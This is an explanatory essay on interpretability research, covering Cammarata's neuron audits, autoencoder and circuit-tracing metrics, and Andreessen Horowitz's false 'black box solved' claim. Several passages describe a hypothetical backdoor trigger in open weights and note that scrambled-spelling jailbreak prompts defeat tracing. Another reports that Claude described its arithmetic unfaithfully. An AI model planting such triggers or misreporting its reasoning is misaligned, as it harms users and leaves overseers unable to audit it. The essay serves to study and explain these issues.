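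The count of identified features is also in doubt. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model were getting different results, and features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that the usual overall scores often could not show whether an autoencoder had picked up anything a model had learned. One possible reason is that text itself has structure, some of which remains after the text passes through a random network. So even a clear label is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned in training.

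### Cammarata's case for reading single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, started OpenAI's 2023 project and helped propose superposition, the idea that led the field to sparse autoencoders. He thinks the main evidence for superposition was misread, and that people can study a network's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

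Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 he, Olah and colleagues presented it as a neuron with unrelated meanings. Years later he went back to the same images to look for one thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he has said that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model.

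The V shape also fits images that the description "cats and cars" would not predict. The neuron responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes suppress it. These results are better evidence than the resemblance between cats and cars, because people can find something in common between any two pictures. Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in the network that detect a pose or shape that cars, dogs and other objects share. He did not show that the old description was false. Head Topics reports that on 30 October he revised the essay to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them.

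Cammarata also tested a prediction of superposition. If a network overlaps unrelated concepts because it has too few neurons, a smaller network should have more muddled neurons than a larger one. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In the small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons covered particular cars. He attributes the muddled neurons in the original's last layers to its design and to weak tools for examining them. When he applied now-common design improvements without changing the network's size or training data, the share of readable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent.

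This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 only sorted pictures into a thousand categories, while a language model has to handle most of the subjects people write about.

For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits, mainly one of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and has promised the details in a companion paper.

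A pole is one end of a neuron's range. The simple neurons described earlier pass on 0 when they are below their threshold, but a neuron in Qwen3-32B can also take strongly negative values. A neuron that tracked French verbs at its positive end and football scores at its negative end would count as two clean poles, but as one neuron with two unrelated jobs. If 90 per cent of poles had one main job and the two ends were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each end.

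When a neuron seems to have several functions, Cammarata usually finds that they are related in a way that is not obvious at first. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that grows smaller branches. In another model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He expected an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

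### Comparing 1.7 per cent with 90 per cent

Cammarata contrasts his new figure with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, which he says came from the project's "most generous measure". The two figures suggest that the readable share of a language model has grown more than fiftyfold in three years. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is good but objects that the increase was not an "apples-to-apples jump".

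The two figures come from different models, one of them from 2019 and much smaller. The 2023 figure counts neurons for which a short description predicted at least half of the variation in activation. The 2026 figure counts poles that appeared to have one main job.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, with modern AI tools. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain much of the rise. Because the model is the same, the rest must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Someone could separate these explanations by applying the 2023 test to the new descriptions, measuring how well they predict the activations of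 the same neurons.

Neurons are often weakly active. Cammarata writes that a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and that one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says that whether these neurons have one job or several depends on how weak an activation one counts and how broad a "job" may be. In the small sets he has looked at most closely, he says, about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures if he considers only strong activations. He gives the percentages as a rough guide because early readers of the essay wanted a number, and he thinks it matters much more why several things share a neuron.

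Superposition would be hardest to rule out in the faint activations. If a model used them to carry information about unrelated concepts, a description based on the strongest activations would miss it. Cammarata responds that the weak activations he has examined mostly add related things.

### What other researchers made of the essay

Reactions to the essay varied widely. One OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, wrote that it might come to be seen as "a major moment in scientific history". Another commenter, whom thezvi quotes, noticed that the most excited people were OpenAI staff who did not work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of the field. He also thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several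 of the examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

Potts's word is fair for the claim that interpretability as a whole may now be within reach, which Cammarata himself calls highly speculative. It understates the strength of the work on InceptionV1, where he retrained the network and others can repeat what he did. The language-model percentages fall somewhere between the two until researchers outside Goodfire have checked them. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has something to gain from optimism. But it also publishes sparse autoencoders, the tool Cammarata now thinks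 people can often do without. In its earlier and equally hopeful post, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company acknowledged that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit".

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still be right elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can have several meanings without any superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and stores two concepts, "cat" as the pair (1, 1) and "car" as the pair (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, and a reader can recover each concept exactly by adding the two activations to get "cat" and subtracting them to get "car". A neuron that responds to cats and cars is therefore not strong evidence for superposition, which supports Cammarata's argument.

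The distinction also limits what Cammarata has shown. Besides its neurons, a language model has lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer, and every neuron adds something to them. In GPT-2 XL, each list has 1,600 numbers and the model has 307,200 neurons, or 192 for each number, so the neurons' contributions have to overlap, however clean each neuron is. The 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 came from lists of this kind, so Cammarata's count of neurons does not make them redundant.

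InceptionV1 provides some evidence that labelling individual neurons leaves out part of what a network detects. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in the network's early layers that were not apparent in any individual neuron, so a list of labels for every neuron would have omitted them. Cammarata could reply that the neurons are sharing work in an ordinary way, without mixing unrelated concepts, because a curve at an in-between angle would partly activate the two neurons tuned to the angles on either side.

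### Why a labelled neuron is not an explained computation

Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Newsroom America's summary does not explain how he reached the figure, which is best read as a personal judgement because "inner workings" can't be counted the way neurons can. But he and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because a person can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses those responses.

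In the three-neuron network described earlier, which is active only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, exact labels for the first two neurons don't determine what the network computes. Those labels would be "how many inputs are 1" and "both inputs are 1". The third neuron subtracts some multiple of the second's output from the first's. If the multiple is 0, the network counts the 1s. If it is 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If it is 2, the output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The labels are exact in all three cases, which differ only in one weight.

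In a network this small, a label on the third neuron would reveal the answer. A language model has no such final neuron. Instead, a great many neurons each slightly raise or lower the scores of possible next words, and labels mostly describe what activates a neuron, leaving out what it does next. Cammarata's tool reported several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the words before each activation. When he looked at what followed, he found that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

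Nanda's objection concerns neurons that act together. He worries that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and many more groups of three or four. Nearly all of these combinations presumably mean nothing in particular, but labels on individual neurons do not show which combinations are meaningful.

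The article *Curve Detectors*, from the earlier period when researchers still studied image models neuron by neuron, argued that the whole network could potentially be reverse-engineered if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. Cammarata's percentages are evidence about the neurons but provide little evidence about the connections.

He expects the work to get easier as it goes on, as with a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. For the same reason, he thinks mapping a whole network may be simpler than searching it for one thing, such as deception, which he suspects is made of many smaller parts that nobody has looked at yet. According to Newsroom America, he has also acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

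## How much of a model's processing can be traced

A label for every neuron would still not show how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Some researchers test their descriptions of a model's activations more directly, by putting them into the model in place of the real activations and checking how well the model still predicts text. If a description leaves out something the model needs, the predictions get worse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to trace the steps between a prompt and an answer, and they reported how often they succeeded.

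### How much the copy explains

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's list of activations, *x*, as a sum of a few features. This sum, *x̂*, is an imperfect copy of *x*. The usual measure of how close it comes is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − Σ(*x* − *x̂*)² ÷ Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

Here *x̄* is the average activation, and the sums run over every number in the lists and over a large sample of text. The first sum is the tool's error, and the second is the error from guessing the average every time. A tool that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1, or 100 per cent.

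*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that each of three feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, out of as many as 34 million. The activations came from one point halfway through the model, so the 65 per cent figure does not cover what the layers before and after that point do.

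Variance explained treats all variation as equally important, but some variation may affect a model's output more than the rest. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and four prompts produced the pairs (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1). A tool that copies the first number exactly but always gives 0 for the second makes a squared error of 1 on each prompt, or 4 in all. Always guessing the average of each number, which is 0, gives a total squared error of 404. The tool therefore explains 1 − 4/404, or about 99 per cent, of the variance. But if the model answers yes when the second number is positive and no when it is negative, the tool has lost the only information that determines the answer. A tool that copied only the second number would explain about 1 per cent of the variance but preserve every answer.

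A perfect score doesn't necessarily mean much either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unlimited dictionary could copy every list of activations exactly by giving each its own entry, without explaining anything about them.

### GPT-4 with one layer replaced

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured how much worse GPT-4's predictions became when they replaced the activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model, with their autoencoder's imperfect copy. They used the model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the word that actually comes next. With an autoencoder of 16 million features, the loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the calculation used in the first and largest stage of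 its training.

By the measure that earlier researchers had used, the same autoencoder looked nearly perfect. That measure compares the copy with setting all the activations at the layer to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the copy) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent. An example with invented losses shows how this fits with the 10 per cent. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss with the layer zeroed is 12. Recovering 98.2 per cent of the difference of 10 leaves a loss of 2.18. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the model would typically give the right word a probability of 11.3 per cent, down from 13.5 per cent. Developers have to spend many times more on training to achieve even that small an improvement. Gao and colleagues explain that zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a very poor copy gets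 a high score by comparison.

The 10 per cent measures how good the copy is, not how much of GPT-4 people understand. A copy can be good even if nobody can interpret its features, and many features in this dictionary had no clear pattern. Gao and colleagues also showed that the standard automated test can give a high score to a description that is too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored highly.

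The researchers ran a test on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019, that required the features to be understood as well as copied. They used an automated method to describe each feature as a set of short word patterns, predicted its activation from the patterns alone, and put the predicted values into the model. The model then predicted text better than a method that guesses each word from the one before it, which is a low bar. But the automated method could describe only simple patterns, so better descriptions might do much better. Cammarata estimated that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. The same test could measure how much of the model's processing those labels capture, by predicting each neuron's activation from its label, running the model on the predictions and seeing how much worse its text became.

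Larger dictionaries make better copies, but they may never make perfect ones. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders. If 32 features are active on each token, it reduces to roughly

unexplained variance ≈ 1.5 × *n*^(−0.16) + 0.20

where *n* is the number of features in the dictionary. This gives 36 per cent unexplained with a million features and 30 per cent with 16 million. Stretched far beyond any dictionary they trained, it gives 25 per cent with a billion features and 22 per cent with a trillion. The last term does not depend on the dictionary's size, so adding features can never bring the error below 20 per cent. Allowing 128 active features lowers the floor only to about 18 per cent. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise or have a structure that a sum of a few features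 cannot capture. If it is noise that the model ignores, leaving it out costs nothing, but the formula cannot show whether it is.

They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A team that keeps its dictionary the same size while its company's models grow will therefore explain less and less of them.

### How Anthropic traced "Austin"

Even a perfect copy of one layer would not show how a model gets from its input to its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 talk to a Stanford class, Batson said his team had found this limitation of its own features unsatisfying. They knew that a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, even indirect ones such as a drive from San Francisco to Marin. But they did not know how the model recognised the bridge or what it did with that information.

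Anthropic researchers published a method called circuit tracing on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests much of it on a small model with 18 layers. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest production model at the time. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude correctly answered "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had seen a similar sentence in training.

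The first step is to build a replacement model. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reads the input to each layer's neurons and predicts their output, using features of which only a few are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces activations at one place in the model, a transcoder can replace the neurons. Each feature can add to the output of its own layer and every later one, so a concept that the model repeats through several layers can appear once instead of many times. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The replacement model keeps the original attention heads.

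A replacement model can run on its own, but it is much less accurate than the original. For the 18-layer model, the best transcoder left only about 11.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, averaged over the layers, yet the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on only 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The test was demanding because the researchers used only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, the result is a real case of the problem in the two-number example, made worse because errors in one layer feed into the next. If each of the model's 17 layers of neurons independently had a 4 per cent chance of an error large enough to change the word, the chance of no such error in any layer would be only about 50 per cent (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

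The researchers therefore patch the replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record which earlier words each attention head draws on, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. The patched model gives exactly the same answer as the original, but only because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed. Nobody can interpret these terms, and a matching answer does not prove that the two models reached it in the same way.

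Next, the researchers draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next words. The strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight:

*A* = *a* × *w*

If the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 2, it contributes 6 to "Texas". If a feature for the word "state" contributes 1 and an error term contributes 3, "Texas" receives 10 in total. "Dallas" then supplies 60 per cent of the input, and 30 per cent comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret. These numbers are invented, but real graphs work the same way, and the contributions to a feature always add up to its total input.

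Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of links. The researchers remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the answer, which usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. In one example, where the model completed a prompt with an acronym, the amount explained falls as the graph gets simpler. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, with a maximum score of 1.

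| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, Batson said, the "Texas" group included features for Texas politics and for phrases such as "everything's bigger in Texas". The simplified diagram links "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas", and also has a weaker direct link between them. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to have reasoned in two steps and used a remembered association at the same time.

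The last step is to test the graph by changing activations in the original model. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features that push the model to name a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas.

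The swap is the strongest evidence for the two-step explanation. A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before seeing the intervention results, so they could not adjust them to fit. They had less confidence in the effects on other features, some of which their intervention method guarantees, so they relied mainly on changes in the model's answers.

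### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they said this was difficult to quantify precisely. The team chose these prompts, which were not a sample of what people ask Claude, and judged which insights were satisfying. Another team using the same method with different prompts and a stricter standard could get a very different number.

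The one-quarter figure is a share of prompts, not of the model's processing. Even in the successful cases, the researchers wrote, their discoveries captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They did not estimate that fraction, so the total share of processing they traced can't be calculated. For the other three-quarters of prompts, they may have found some of the mechanism without finding a satisfying account of the answer.

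The prompts were short, "with only tens of words" according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers. This is consistent with the figure of about 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, that Frazier mentioned in his interview with Batson. Frazier noted that the law professors he encourages to use AI upload whole essays. Anthropic said it would need a better method, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results, to handle the thousands of words of reasoning that newer models produce.

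Tracing is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues reported that an experienced person could spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours. In its summary, Anthropic gives the time as "a few hours", which may include the tests that follow. Each graph explains only the next token on one prompt. At one to two hours each, tracing every token of a 100-token reply would take 100 to 200 hours, or about two and a half to five working weeks. Much of that work would overlap because neighbouring tokens share a good deal of processing, and many tokens are too predictable to be worth tracing.

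The transcoder's reconstruction error, 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, is the closest the papers come to measuring the share of Claude's processing left unexplained. That is nearly twice the error on the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features and more of them were active. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models are harder to copy. The error covers only the neurons' outputs and leaves out the choices that attention heads make, so it does not mean that Anthropic had explained 78 per cent of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It can also greatly understate the loss of ability, as it did for the 18-layer model.

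Ameisen and colleagues had a stricter measure, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. In one example from the 18-layer model, the graph scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement, so 39 per cent of the influence came from error terms, which nobody could explain. When they built the graph with a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness hardly changed, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

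### Why the other prompts resist

Many failures come from attention. A graph shows what information attention heads moved from one word to another, but not why they attended to the earlier word. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", which any reader could have guessed. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in smaller models by other methods, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their graph was a step backwards in this respect.

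Gaps in an attribution graph matter more when nobody already knows the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options (A), (B) and (C). It answered (B). The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then examined the case by hand and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, but said much of their explanation was conjecture.

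On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error terms. In one example, Claude refused a request to write a program that searches for passwords, although the user had scrambled the spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. They thought the transcoder had probably done badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness for studying attempts to get round a model's rules, which often use disguised wording.

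The graph also leaves out inactive features, though some answers depend on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. To explain why a model gave a made-up answer, a researcher may need to know why its "can't answer" features were inactive, which a graph of active features won't show. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

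Labels on the traced parts can also be wrong. The researchers could check their labels unusually well for arithmetic, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They asked how much worse their labels must be for something like the many variations of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

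The results of the interventions do not always match the explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the final 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given an answer ending in 2 (6 + 6 = 12), but Claude answered 91.

As a broader check, the researchers changed activations in both the patched replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The differences grew with each further layer, mainly in the size of the effects. The links in a graph are therefore most reliable when they span few layers, but explaining a whole answer requires tracing from the first layers to the last.

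### One layer in 2023, short prompts in 2025

Batson describes his team as progressing from a one-layer model to short prompts on a production model, and the dates of its papers match his account. Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023, Templeton and colleagues in May 2024, and the two tracing papers came out in March 2025.

Both the models and the measure changed from one paper to the next. In 2023 the team asked whether features had clear meanings, in 2024 how much of one layer's activations they could reproduce, and in 2025 whether people could follow how a model reached an answer. The 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and the 78 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku don't show an improvement, because the first is a minimum for the activations in the middle of one model and the second is an average for the neurons' outputs throughout another. The progress is that researchers can now answer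 new kinds of question.

Anthropic later made it easier to build on the 2025 method. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for popular models with public weights and explore them on Neuronpedia's website. Anthropic said the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Outsiders could use the software to check how often tracing works on randomly chosen prompts, with more than one person judging whether an explanation is good enough.

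In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (31 July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues described a way to explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and added this information to the graphs. The Aunt Sally and Second World War examples lacked it. If the team kept the same prompts and standard, a higher success rate on such prompts would mean that the method had improved. Lindsey and colleagues called the method a stepping stone and expected researchers to replace it in time. They doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best way to describe a model in the long run.

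## The claim that the black-box problem had been resolved, and the replies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the President of the United States that the black-box problem had been resolved. The firm repeated the claim to the British Parliament, and one of its partners made it to a group of US senators. Each time, the firm was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, which in this debate mostly means models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, more than a year after the firm made the claim to the President, Anthropic's researchers could still satisfactorily explain Claude's answers on only about a quarter of the short prompts they tried.

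### One sentence in three documents

The letter to President Biden came first. Judging by the post's ID number, the firm posted it on X on 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce the sentence at issue in If Anyone Builds It. The firm acknowledged that people who want safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes because the reasons for their outputs are hidden, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It presented this as a guarantee of the integrity of open-source models.

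The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. The other signers were Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta; the programmer John Carmack, whose start-up is trying to build human-level AI; the economist Tyler Cowen; and about a dozen more. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it had a direct interest in keeping open models free of restrictions.

Andreessen Horowitz sent the same sentence to a House of Lords committee that was holding an inquiry into large language models. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee called for evidence between July and September 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares place the firm's submission after its letter to Biden, in which case it arrived late. The firm seems to have adapted an American text. In fragments reposted online as *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language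 Models*, it praises Britain's place as a "technological beacon" but still describes "America's AI leadership" as crucial.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the claim to the Senate in a statement for a forum on 6 December 2023 about AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". He wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). The statement also includes the passage about America's leadership, almost word for word. The three documents evidently share a draft, so they count as a single assertion.

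The Senate forums took place behind closed doors, and there is no public record of whether anyone there challenged Casado. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, was well placed to do so. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) listed him among the participants.

### Testing the argument

Casado's statement shows what the sentence was for. He compared open-source software to peer review, with "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" looking for flaws in every line, and concluded that this scrutiny makes overbearing regulation unnecessary. An obvious objection is that nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read code. The claim about the black box answers that objection. Set out in steps, the argument is:

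1. Recent advances have made the reasoning behind AI models' conclusions visible.
2. Because outsiders can see that reasoning in open models, they will find the flaws, which ensures the models' integrity.
3. Safety rules for open models therefore lose one of their grounds.

Neither the firm nor Casado named any of the advances, although Casado opened his statement by complaining that people who warn of catastrophe offer "minimal or no data". They most likely meant interpretability research. A month before the letter, Anthropic's researchers had extracted features from a one-layer model, and earlier that year OpenAI had found that few of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored well. Neither the one-layer model nor GPT-2 XL was sold as a chatbot, and neither project traced a model's reasoning from a question to an answer. Anthropic did not publish features from one of its commercial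 models until May 2024. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team still called mechanistic interpretability "a small field", though a fast-growing one.

The firm might instead have meant that chatbots could explain their answers. They could already do so fluently in 2023, but such explanations are unreliable. Claude, for example, described carrying the one in a sum it had done another way. Or the firm might have meant the release of model weights. This gives outsiders access to the numbers, but the letter claimed more than that, saying that "the logic" was no longer hidden. The first premise is false on all three readings.

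The second premise is partly right. Integrity can mean that nobody has tampered with a file, and a user can check this without knowing what any weight does, by comparing a short code calculated from the download with the one that the developer published. Casado was talking about hidden flaws, and access to the weights helps with those too. In January 2024, Stephen Casper of MIT and his colleagues argued that auditors who can see a model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) can run stronger attacks on it and interpret it more thoroughly than auditors who see only its answers. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process*, which advocates of open models sent to a US government agency in March 2024, quotes this conclusion. This argument for openness does not depend on anyone having solved the black-box problem.

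Access to a model's weights helps auditors find flaws but cannot ensure that there are none. Suppose someone trains a model to put a security hole in any program it writes when the request contains a particular five-word sequence, then publishes the weights. With 50,000 words to choose from, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences. An auditor testing a billion a second would need about ten million years to try them all. With the weights, the auditor could search far more efficiently by calculating which changes to a request push the model towards bad code, but a failed search would not prove that the trigger did not exist. In ordinary source code, the trigger would be a line that a careful reader could find and delete. Publishing the weights also gives attackers the same access as auditors, and a developer who discovers a flaw cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

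Even if both premises were true, they would support only a modest conclusion, because some safety rules are meant to prevent misuse, and a criminal could misuse a model that its makers understood perfectly. Refuting the first premise, however, does not show that any particular rule is a good one. Most of Casado's statement made other arguments: that rules would entrench a few large companies, that academics need open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that the United States could lose its lead over China. Horowitz repeated the first of these in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), where he called parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain). These arguments do not depend on Casado's sentence about black boxes, but without it his claim about security would be open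 to the obvious objection.

### Nanda, Carmack and Casado

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was among the researchers who objected. "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false," he wrote, adding that it was outside the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation. He was criticizing the people who made the claim as well as the claim itself, and that criticism fits LeCun better than Cowen, an economist who may have relied on the letter's technical signatories.

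In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that no AI researcher would support the claim the firm had made to the Lords. He concluded that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was "committing perjury". The perjury charge is legally doubtful, because perjury requires an oath and people do not normally swear to written evidence of this kind. His claim about researchers also needs qualifying, since LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, had signed a letter containing the same sentence. However, signing a long letter is weak evidence of agreeing with every line, and Carmack soon provided an example.

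On 7 June 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely posted admissions by Carmack and Casado on X. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was not true. Neither is known to have defended the claim by citing research he had misread.

The admissions show that the claim was false. Whether it was a lie depends on whether the people who drafted it knew that in 2023, and no public document shows that they did. Carelessness would explain Carmack's signature and could explain how the sentence got into three documents without anyone at the firm stopping it. It does not explain what happened after June 2024, when Casado knew that he had given a Senate forum false information.

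Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted either government to correct the record. They campaign for strict limits on AI and could not have known about a private letter, but the public documents are consistent with their claim. The copy of Casado's statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website contains the original sentence and no correction. In Britain, the committee was still publishing documents from its inquiry months after its report came out, including a government response from 2 May 2024 and ministerial correspondence from 23 May, both listed in UK Parliament's *Large language models*.

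### What the senators and the Lords concluded

The Senate AI Working Group, the bipartisan group of senators behind the forums, published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024 that did not treat the black-box problem as solved. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes a passage in which the senators noted that people call some AI systems "black boxes", and that this could leave it unclear whether the companies that run them are obeying existing laws. They were particularly concerned with cases in which US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. The wording is cautious and does not mention Casado, so it shows only that the subject was still on their agenda after his assurance.

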